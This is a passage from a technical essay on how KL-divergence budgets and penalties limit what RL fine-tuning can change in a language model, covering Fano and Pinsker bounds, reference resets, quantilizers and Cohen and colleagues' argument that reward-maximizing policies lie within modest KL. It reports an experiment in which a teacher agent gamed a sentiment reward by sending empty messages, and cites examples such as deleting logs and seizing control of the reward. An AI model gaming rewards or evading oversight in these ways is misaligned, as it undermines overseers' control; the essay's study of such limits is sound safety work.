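Finding the ceiling exactly takes a computer, but there is a simple approximation. The left side equals $q\ln\frac{1}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-p} - H(q)$, where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy of a coin is at most ln 2. Dropping the first and replacing the second gives

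$$q \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

In *Fano's inequality for random variables*, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) prove a more general version of this result by the same two steps. Their version also covers scores anywhere between 0 and 1, so $p$ and $q$ could be average severity ratings instead of probabilities.

The exact ceilings look like this:

| Probability under the reference | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 20 nats |
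|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 15.5% | 62% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 27% | 97% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 20.5% |

If the reference shows a behavior once in 10,000 episodes, a KL budget of one nat can raise its probability to 15.5%, close to the simple bound of 18.4%. If the behavior's reference probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰, even 20 nats can't raise it above about 21%.

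So a KL budget hardly restrains behaviors that the reference model shows occasionally. A behavior must be extremely rare under the reference for the budget to restrain it much, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the reference probability $p$. Making a behavior 100,000 times rarer, from one in 10,000 to one in a billion, only lowers the one-nat ceiling from 15.5% to 5.9%. Lowering it to 1% would require a $p$ of about e⁻¹⁰⁶.

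Reciting a particular string of 43 random digits has a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰ if the reference model has no information about the string. A KL budget is therefore pretty good at stopping training from installing an arbitrary secret that the model then recites in most episodes. But people often write about deleting logs, flattering users and lying about test results, and there are countless ways to word each of these, so a language model's probability of doing any of them is unlikely to be anywhere near e⁻¹⁰⁰.

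The same arithmetic applies to losing a good behavior. If the reference model refuses 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful requests, a KL budget of one nat allows a policy that complies with 15.5% of them.

These are worst cases, in which training uses the whole budget on one behavior. An ordinary run uses much of its KL on style, format and whatever else increases reward, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

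### Pinsker's inequality

A better-known limit, Pinsker's inequality, is that no event's probability can change by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$. This is the same bound as for pass-or-fail rewards, with a score of 1 for episodes that show the behavior and 0 for the rest.

Pinsker's inequality allows the same increase in probability whatever $p$ is, so its ceiling is accurate for common behaviors but much too high for rare ones. If the reference shows a behavior half the time, Pinsker gives a ceiling of 57.1% for a budget of 0.01 nats, which matches the exact ceiling to a tenth of a percentage point. If the reference shows it once in 10,000 episodes, Pinsker gives 7.1% for the same budget, while the exact ceiling is 0.38%.

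Pinsker's bound rules nothing out once the KL reaches 2 nats. A drift of 0.01 nats per token reaches that after 200 tokens, so the bound is useless for most whole-episode figures. The logarithmic bound exceeds 100% whenever $p$ is larger than half of $e^{-K}$, so it rules nothing out for a behavior that the reference shows half the time, whatever $K$ is.

### Budgets don't add across resets

When developers reset the reference between training stages, two stages of 1 nat each allow far more change than one stage of 2 nats, even though the total budget is the same.

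If the behavior again starts at a probability of one in 10,000, a single budget of 2 nats lets it reach about 28%. If the developers instead train in two stages of 1 nat each, the first stage can raise it to 15.5%. They then make that policy the new reference, and the second stage can raise it to about 79%. The final policy is 6.8 nats from the original model, although the KL divergence measured in each stage was never more than 1 nat.

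To see where the extra 4.8 nats come from, call the original policy $\pi_0$ and the policies after each stage $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_1) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right]$$

The first stage limited the average of $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ over the outputs of $\pi_1$, but the formula uses the average over the outputs of $\pi_2$. The behavior's log ratio after the first stage was 7.3 nats, which fit within the budget because it counted in only 15.5% of episodes. The second stage makes those episodes common, and because of the reset, the 7.3 nats don't count against the budget again.

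Splitting the budget into stages makes the most difference for very rare behaviors. With three 1-nat stages, a behavior that starts at one in a billion can reach 5.9% after the first stage, 58% after the second, and certainty after the third. A single 3-nat budget would allow at most 17%.

Resets also matter when training uses a penalty instead of a cap. In the earlier cheating example, one round at a penalty coefficient of 0.05 raised a model's cheating rate from one in a billion episodes to one in 18 million. Five such rounds with resets between them would raise it to about one in three.

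That calculation assumes every round reaches its optimum, but a run of a million episodes would probably never sample a one-in-a-billion cheat. A behavior with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 100 times in the same run, so the two-stage rise to 79% is much more realistic.

In ordinary post-training, each stage usually measures KL from the model it started with, so the reference resets at every new stage. Some methods add more resets because, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, the accumulated KL from a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective, and training stalls after a few hundred steps. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, avoids this by periodically resetting both the reference and the optimizer state.

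Huang and colleagues include periodic resets of the reference model as an option in their method, and credit DeepSeek-R1 with the practice. When they tried keeping the base model as the reference, performance fell rapidly. So developers have good practical reasons to reset, but they lose any bound relative to the original model unless they measure the final policy's KL from it. That only requires running the original model over a sample of the final policy's outputs, which takes little compute compared with training.

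### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

The event bound takes $p$ as given. Researchers have long disputed how small $p$ can be for the things that reinforcement learning teaches. Some hold that training with verifiable rewards only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, while others hold that it builds new abilities.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model's output layer gives every token, and therefore every finite text, some positive probability. The dispute is about whether a solution is merely rare or so rare that nobody would ever see it. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

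Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the skeptics in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

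With enough attempts, a model can guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is close to impossible because the code has to pass every test.

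They also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions. This is weaker evidence because it comes from two competition problems with 16 solutions each, and because predictability is averaged over tokens, so it could miss a few decisive steps that the base model would hardly ever take.

They also found that adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is the opposite of what you'd want from a penalty meant to preserve what the reference model could do, but it fits the asymmetry of the usual KL, which penalizes dropping outputs very little.

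ProRL argued that longer training does take models beyond what their base model can do. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, compared its models with the base model, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of ProRL's model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both models solved 2,388.

On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised one-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both the original and trained models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model led the original by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed it by 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three tasks, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. Training therefore expanded the range of problems the model could solve in some areas, but the losses elsewhere were larger.

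Newer results on small and mid-sized models have often looked the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 64 attempts.

### The case for new abilities

*KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, the trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 from the base model, GLM 4.5 Air. This isn't very strong evidence of a new ability, because the curves in Yue's experiments often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and a crossing here could easily come after 16.

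*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a much better experiment. Nobody knows everything in an ordinary language model's training data, so the researchers trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar, in which a rule might replace "dff" with "b". The training data contained only chains of single rule applications. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens for the harder strings, so the model needed shortcuts.

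On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step because the grammar was fully known. The model first got better at applying single rules. Later it began merging several rules into one step, and by about iteration 12,500 these merged steps were more common than single-rule steps. Late in training, most merged steps reused shortcuts the model had found earlier.

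They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the harder circuits in 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts per circuit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also applied a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on 7 of the 9 circuits that tested it.

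We can still describe this as raising probabilities, but of individual steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps a model can already manage, which lets it produce long solutions that were previously absent. Suppose a solution takes ten independent steps, and the reference model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then completes the whole solution about once in 170,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly find nothing. If training raises each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 60% of the time. This counts as a new ability if we judge by whole solutions, and as sharpening if we judge by steps.

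Models can't easily learn from problems where every training attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem, so if all of them get zero, the reward gives no direction for the update. Across five models, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. Their method finished 9.8 points above the starting models, but it also gave the models worked solutions from a stronger teacher for 20 problems in each of three rounds, so part of that gain presumably came from the teacher.

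This fits the theoretical result, cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that reinforcement learning often can't succeed unless the base model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability. The grammar experiment avoids this problem by including easier strings, which the model can learn from before it succeeds on the hard ones.

The outcome of this argument matters surprisingly little for KL budgets. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3%. Going from 0.3% to certainty takes only 5.8 nats. The ten-step solution takes about 9.6 nats if training improves every step as described. An ability that counts as "new" because the model failed all 1,024 attempts before training can therefore take few nats to install. A few thousand attempts also aren't enough to distinguish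 a success rate of one in 100,000 from one of e⁻¹⁰⁰.

The grammar result matters for safety testing. If the reference model can already produce each step of a bad plan, sampling it thousands of times without seeing the whole plan is weak reassurance.

### Capping every output's probability ratio

A KL budget lets a one-in-10,000 behavior reach 15.5% because it limits only the average log ratio. The stricter alternative is to limit the ratio itself, so that the trained policy never makes any output more than $C$ times as probable as the reference did. Summing over all outputs that show a behavior gives

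$$q \le C\,p$$

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) is based on this idea. A quantilizer ranks a reference distribution's possible actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction 1/$C$ of the probability, and samples from it in proportion to the reference probabilities. With $C$ = 10, it samples from the best 10% of the reference distribution. No other policy that respects the cap achieves a higher expected utility.

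The guarantee covers harms that the designers haven't thought of or can't measure. For any cost function that is never negative, the expected cost is at most $C$ times what it was under the reference, because no output becomes more than $C$ times as probable.

A quantilizer with $C$ = 10 has a KL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and can raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 behavior to at most one in 1,000. Other policies with the same KL can raise it to 32%, by making that behavior about 3,200 times as probable and everything else about a third less probable. A policy can exploit a heavy-tailed reward in the same way, with almost no KL.

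Caps on the ratio multiply across resets. Two stages that each allow a factor of 2.7, the most that a quantilizer with 1 nat could use, together allow a factor of 7.4. A behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can then reach at most 7.4 in 10,000, whereas two KL budgets of 1 nat each would let it reach 79%.

Best-of-n selection has the same protection. A behavior can only appear in the chosen response if it appears in at least one of the n candidates, so its probability can't rise by more than a factor of n. Choosing the best of 16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats and raises the probability of a one-in-10,000 behavior to at most 0.16%. Another policy with the same KL could raise it to 26%, so judging best-of-n by its KL alone greatly overestimates the risk.

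A KL penalty also limits how much more probable a behavior can become. If training reaches the optimum and the reward runs from 0 to 1, fine-tuning can multiply the behavior's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Unfortunately, that limit is about 485 million at β = 0.05.

Not everyone uses a tight cap on the ratio, mainly because it limits rare good behavior as much as rare bad behavior. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a cap of 10 keeps the success rate at or below 1%. The cap sacrifices less when the reward is normally distributed. The best a cap of 10 allows is to sample only from the top 10% of outputs, which average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.15 for the best policy with the same KL.

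Long texts are also a problem, because small changes in style multiply across tokens into enormous probability ratios. Capping the ratio at 10 for a 2,000-token response allows a KL of only about 0.001 nats per token. You could instead apply the cap to actions, such as which file an agent deletes, and let the wording vary freely. But then you have to decide in advance which differences count as actions, and the guarantee no longer covers harm done through the wording.

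Finally, the guarantee depends on how safe the reference is. If one in 10,000 of its episodes would be a disaster, a tenfold increase would make that one in 1,000.

### Training against every policy in a KL ball

All of this assumes that someone controls the fine-tuning. A company that releases a model's weights doesn't control what others do with them, and even benign fine-tuning can erode safety training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the set of policies within some KL budget of the released model (a "KL ball") as everything that later fine-tuning might produce, and train the model so that even the worst policy in the ball keeps a high reward.

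The worst policy is easy to find. It is the tilted policy with the sign of the reward reversed, so it multiplies each output's probability by $e^{-r/\lambda}$, where λ now acts as a penalty coefficient like β. Substituting it in turns the problem into maximizing

$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

averaged over prompts, minus the usual KL penalty. Low rewards dominate the exponential, so the model gains more from fixing its worst answers than from improving its best ones. For a ball of small radius ρ, the objective is roughly the average reward minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. That is the square-root reward bound in its downward direction, since a model whose reward hardly varies has little to lose from a small change of policy.

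Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, using either standard GRPO or their own method, and then fine-tuned the models on programming. Before the programming stage, all the models scored about 73% on MATH500, a maths benchmark. Afterwards, the GRPO model scored 42.3% and the best model trained with their method scored 64.5%. Their method did better than GRPO at all seven values of λ they tried, with nearly the same programming scores. It also helped models trained to refuse harmful requests keep more of their refusals after later fine-tuning on harmless data.

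These results don't show that the models are safe against every policy in the ball. The theory measures the ball's radius over whole responses, but Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ using KL per token, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.3 nats in most of their fine-tuning runs. At 0.3 nats per token, a response of only 100 tokens has a KL of 30 nats. A ball of that size contains a policy that always does something the released model would do once in ten trillion responses.

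## Switching to a policy the reference already contains

The planner that switched destinations needed only 0.69 nats, however long its route was, because the reference could already plan both routes. Similar reasoning limits the KL needed to switch to any policy the reference already contains, even one that affects every decision in an episode.

### The bound and where the nats go

Suppose the reference acts as if it picked a policy at random at the start of each episode and then kept to it. With probability *w* it picks a latent policy $\pi_L$, a coherent way of behaving that it seldom shows. Otherwise it behaves normally:

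$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = w\,\pi_L(y \mid x) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{rest}}(y \mid x)$$

Neither term can be negative, so every episode $y$ has a reference probability of at least $w\,\pi_L(y \mid x)$. The ratio of $\pi_L$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ therefore never exceeds 1/*w*, and the average of its logarithm can't exceed ln(1/*w*):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_L \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_L(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_L(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

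This bound doesn't depend on the length of the episode. If *w* = 0.001, following the latent policy for a whole episode requires at most 6.9 nats, whether the episode has 200 tokens or 20 million. Over 2,000 tokens, that averages 0.0035 nats per token, about the same as shifting a coin flip from 50–50 to 54–46. The planner's switch is the case *w* = 1/2.

Most of this KL comes early in the episode. As the text grows, it provides more evidence about which policy is generating it, and the reference's predictions shift toward that policy's. Let $w_t$ be the weight that Bayes' rule gives the latent policy after $t$ tokens. The log ratio for the text so far is exactly $\ln(w_t/w)$, so KL builds up only while the weight is rising.

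Suppose a model answers a long series of questions. The latent policy always answers in one line, the rest of the reference does so one time in ten, and the two are otherwise identical. The latent policy starts with a weight of 0.001 in the reference. The first one-line answer adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence and raises that weight to 0.0099. The next four answers add 2.2, 1.7, 0.6 and 0.09 nats. By then the latent policy has 99% of the weight, and the next thousand answers add only 0.01 nats in total, because the reference now has enough one-line answers in its context to continue the same way by itself.

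The reward from a switch, however, can keep accumulating. If the latent policy earns 0.01 more reward per answer and the penalty coefficient is 0.05, the KL penalty for the switch is about 0.35, and the extra reward equals the penalty after about 35 answers. So if rewards add up over an episode, a KL penalty discourages a switch less in longer episodes. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, *w* is the latent policy's prior probability and the reward is evidence in its favor.

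### What has to be true of the reference

The proof only requires that no episode be more than 1/*w* times as probable under the latent policy as under the reference, so the reference doesn't need an actual mechanism for switching between policies. Whenever this condition holds, we can subtract $w\,\pi_L$ from the reference and rescale what is left to get $\pi_{\text{rest}}$.

This condition is still hard to meet for long texts, because small differences multiply across tokens. The bound covers the latent policy exactly as the reference would carry it out, with the same skills and phrasing. Making the policy more competent or improving its prose takes extra KL.

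The latent policy also has to persist. Suppose that before each reply, the reference has a 1% chance of dropping it. Keeping to the policy for 200 replies then adds at most 200 × ln(1/0.99), or about 2 nats, to the KL divergence. With a 10% chance of dropping it, the maximum rises to about 21 nats, and the length of the conversation matters again. A latent policy that the reference can't keep up for long is therefore much harder to install than its starting weight suggests.

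Within one model, the weight *w* also varies with the prompt. A request for a villain's monologue gives villainous policies far more weight than a request to fix a spreadsheet does.

The latent policy returns to its original weight at the start of each conversation, so a trained model that follows it in 1,000 separate conversations needs 6.9 nats in each, or about 6,900 in total. A cap of 10 nats per conversation allows this. If the 10-nat cap instead covered all 1,000 conversations together, the model could follow the latent policy in only about 8 of them, compared with 1 under the reference.

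An agent that keeps notes can avoid most of the repeated KL. If the latent policy wrote the notes and they appear in the next prompt, the reference conditions on them and gives that policy a higher weight from the start. Prompt text doesn't count toward the KL.

### A total budget or a per-token budget

Average KL per token is a poor guide to this kind of change. Over a 65,536-token agent run, 0.01 nats per token is enough to switch to a latent policy with a weight of about $10^{-285}$ in the reference. It's hard to think of any coherent policy to which a language model would assign so low a weight.

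A fixed total budget per episode is better, but it has to be very small to prevent a switch. With *w* = 0.001, a budget of 5 nats lets the trained model follow the latent policy in 80% of episodes, and even 1 nat lets it do so in 22%.

A small total KL budget also interferes with ordinary learning, which often improves many decisions slightly. A total of 20 nats allows an average of 0.01 nats per token for a 2,000-token response, but only 0.0003 for a 65,536-token run. So as episodes get longer, a fixed total restricts gradual improvements and small persistent biases like the purchasing assistant's more tightly, without making a switch any harder.

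Developers could instead cap the KL at each token separately. This would prevent a switch that needs 2.3 nats at a single point, but it would also prevent useful changes that depend on a single decision. For example, raising the refusal rate on a dangerous request from 1% to 50% took 1.61 nats at one choice.

Neither a per-token KL cap nor a KL total establishes whether real reference models contain the policies we should worry about. One argument is that a sufficiently good imitator of humans will always contain a policy that maximizes reward, even if no human would behave that way.

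### The argument from open-minded imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study an agent whose reference policy is a Bayesian imitator, which uses records of trusted people's actions to predict what they would do next. It averages the predictions of many possible models of those people, weighting each model by how well it fits the data. This makes it a mixture, as the ln(1/*w*) bound requires. Pretrained language models also predict human text, but nobody builds them as explicit mixtures of this kind.

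They want a KL budget because nobody can write down a perfect reward. They cite earlier work arguing that a capable enough agent could get the highest reward by taking control of whatever sets the reward and keeping people from interfering. If so, a budget that permits near-maximal reward has failed.

An imitator trained on 10,000 episodes in which nobody deleted the logs shouldn't conclude that people never delete them. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, gives deletion a probability of 1 in 10,002 in the next episode, even if the true probability is zero. Making deletion certain would then take 9.2 nats of KL. With a million clean episodes it would take 13.8 nats, so a hundred times as much data adds only 4.6.

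That example assumes that the next episode resembles the earlier ones. In a new kind of situation, the data may provide almost no evidence about what the people would do, so the imitator has to give significant probability to many behaviors. Reinforcement learning can then find whichever one earns the most reward and make it common.

Cohen and colleagues add that reward-maximizing policies are simple to describe. A program that searches for the actions with the highest expected reward can be short, even if running it takes an enormous amount of computation. An imitator that follows Occam's razor gives simple explanations more weight, so it needs more evidence to rule out simple behavior. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a near-optimal policy lies within a modest KL of the imitator, however well-behaved the people it imitates were.

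### Theorem 1 and its proof

Cohen and colleagues make "simple" precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions, and a program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written $K(\cdot)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it.

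The theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened before and happens now. For any achievable target value $v$ below the optimum, there is a policy that scores above $v$ from then on, and whose KL from the imitator $\xi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < \Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d$$

Here $U$ is the utility function, $h$ is the history so far and $\xi(h)$ is the probability the imitator assigned to $h$. The constant $d$ accounts for the code needed to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements. The KL covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, under the observations that make it largest.

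The proof is a neat application of the mixture bound:

1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture. Write a second program that behaves identically until $E$ happens, and from then on searches for actions that score above $v$ and takes them.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer than the first, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times as large.
3. Before $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of earlier data can change the ratio of their weights.
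4. Do this for every program in the mixture. Together, the modified programs have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ happens.
5. All of them now follow the same reward-seeking policy. That policy therefore has weight $w \ge 2^{-\Delta}$, and ln(1/*w*) is at most Δ ln 2 nats, or simply Δ bits.

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 where this derivation multiplies by it. With natural logarithms, that gives a bound about twice as large, which is still true.)

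A utility function that just sums rewards adds little to Δ. The term with $v$ is there because the search needs a stopping condition, and choosing a convenient target keeps that term small.

The formula doesn't include the amount of training data. More data can help only by already including the simple events, so that new events take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in your last month of life with the simplest one in your second month. They also prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

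This last result is less worrying than it sounds because it covers events at any future time. The proof uses the moment when the clock reaches some easily described number, which could be extremely far off. For a system that runs for a year, only that year's events matter. But a weaker version of the result is surely right, since self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

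An agent can also wait to deviate from the reference. Imitating the reference perfectly uses no KL, so an agent that does this until something new happens still has its whole lifetime budget.

The theorem is a much stronger argument against per-token budgets than against small total budgets. Suppose the search code, the utility function and the description of the event fit into 100 bytes, which seems optimistic. Then Δ is 800 bits and the bound is 555 nats. That is far above a 20-nat budget for one episode, so the theorem doesn't show that such a budget fails. Over a lifetime of a million tokens, however, 555 nats is less than 0.0006 nats per token.

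### Distance from the imitator and distance from the person

Even without Solomonoff induction, staying close to an imitator doesn't mean staying close to the people it imitates, because KL doesn't obey the triangle inequality. With ordinary distances, two towns that are each within 5 km of a third must be within 10 km of each other. But Cohen and colleagues prove that two policies can each have an arbitrarily small KL from the imitator while the KL between them is infinite.

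Suppose the trusted people never delete the logs, and the imitator deletes them once in 1,000 episodes. The KL from people to imitator is 0.001 nats, which is excellent by the usual measure. If a trained policy is identical to the imitator, the KL from policy to imitator is zero, but the KL from policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes deletes the logs and the people never do.

The gap can also be large when no action has zero probability. If people delete the logs once in a billion episodes and the imitator does so once in 10,000, the KL from people to imitator is only 0.0001 nats. Making deletion certain takes 20.7 nats measured from the people but only 9.2 measured from the imitator. Training an imitator keeps the KL from people to imitator small, which hardly penalizes the imitator for giving some probability to things people wouldn't do.

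Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be much worse. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a cap on it, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when the reference is the trusted people themselves. A cap of 0.05 lets a catastrophe that the reference would never cause happen 5% of the time, while any finite KL budget keeps its probability at zero.

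### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The reference policy was also the Mixtral base model.

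The experimenters first tried a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, but couldn't find one that worked. Once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a larger coefficient the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a policy with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. The policy adjusts Mixtral's token probabilities, and one of its outputs sets how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. During the first half of training, they raised the budget gradually from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats.

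With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges take very few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one episode. It also learned to replace double line breaks with single ones, which made room for more exchanges.

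The agent used much of its budget in the first few messages. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, the base model became more likely to produce another, so further silence took very little KL. The same thing happened with the one-line answers. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence as reliably and kept the double line breaks, but it still used nearly all its budget on establishing the pattern, with moderate success.

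GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. More optimization made the teacher worse and more monotonous.

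Next, the experimenters doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budgets the same and trained for another 3 million steps. The 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often, even though the KL per token was half as large, which you might expect to bring behavior closer to the base model's. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total KL instead of KL per token.

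A KL budget of ten nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the base model already does it once in 22,026 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral, which is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. But this is a guess about the training data, which nobody checked, and web text might well include worksheets and script templates with blank turns.

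The experiment also doesn't test the part of the theory that matters most for new objectives. In the theorem, the reference contains a policy that behaves simply because it maximizes reward. Silence is instead simple because it is a repeated pattern, and it happened to score well. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their agent might have acquired the aim of getting positive replies, or only a habit of sending empty messages. Including a student who became upset when ignored would have helped distinguish the two, but the experiment had none.

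The sample is small too. It covers one model, one task and one easily exploited reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The experimenters discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent learned to get much less reward than the others.

### Do real models contain a reward maximizer?

The obvious objection is that language models aren't Solomonoff inductors. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction idealizes careful, open-minded reasoning, so if it fails, we should worry more as real systems come closer to reasoning that way. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

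This reply supports the preference for simplicity but not the rest of the theorem. The mixture in the proof includes programs that can search for as long as necessary. A language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't contain a near-perfect planner just because the planner has a short description. It can contain only reward-seeking policies that the network can run. For a weak model, such a policy may be barely better than imitation. A model that can already plan for hours in text it writes to itself could contain a much better one.

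The weight of such a policy in a language model could also be far higher than the theorem's minimum of $2^{-\Delta}$, which counts only programs that suddenly turn into reward maximizers. A language model's training data contains many descriptions of ambitious people, ruthless companies and scheming machines. The mixture bound applies to a policy that imitates any of these, however long its description is. Fine-tuning experiments have measured shifts toward unwanted personas in real models.

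Another objection is that the misbehavior was crude. Anyone reading the transcripts would notice a silent teacher, and repetition is probably one of the easiest patterns for a language model to continue. A policy that flatters the student, or manipulates them over many turns, would have to remain coherent without such an obvious pattern. The experiment doesn't show how many nats that would take. The bound applies in the same way to crude and subtle policies, so the number depends on how probable each is under the reference and how long the reference keeps it up.

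The mixture bound is certain, but the claim about reward maximizers is speculative. The bound does not determine which objectives a particular model could adopt within a small KL budget.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, an idea from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the demonstrator is asked to choose the action instead.

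Suppose three plausible models give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 0%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average them and take the action fairly often, while the pessimistic imitator never takes it. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

This fixes the problem with the triangle inequality. If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Lower reference probabilities mean higher KL, so every policy is at least as far from the pessimistic imitator as from the demonstrator:

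$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

Here $\nu_\alpha$ is the pessimistic imitator, $\mu$ is the demonstrator, and α controls how implausible a model can be before it is dropped from the set. Keeping a policy within 10 nats of the imitator now guarantees that it is within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If α is smaller than δ times the demonstrator's starting weight, the demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

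Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a made-up travel agency with three clients. The demonstrator chose four restaurant features for each request, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, out of roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

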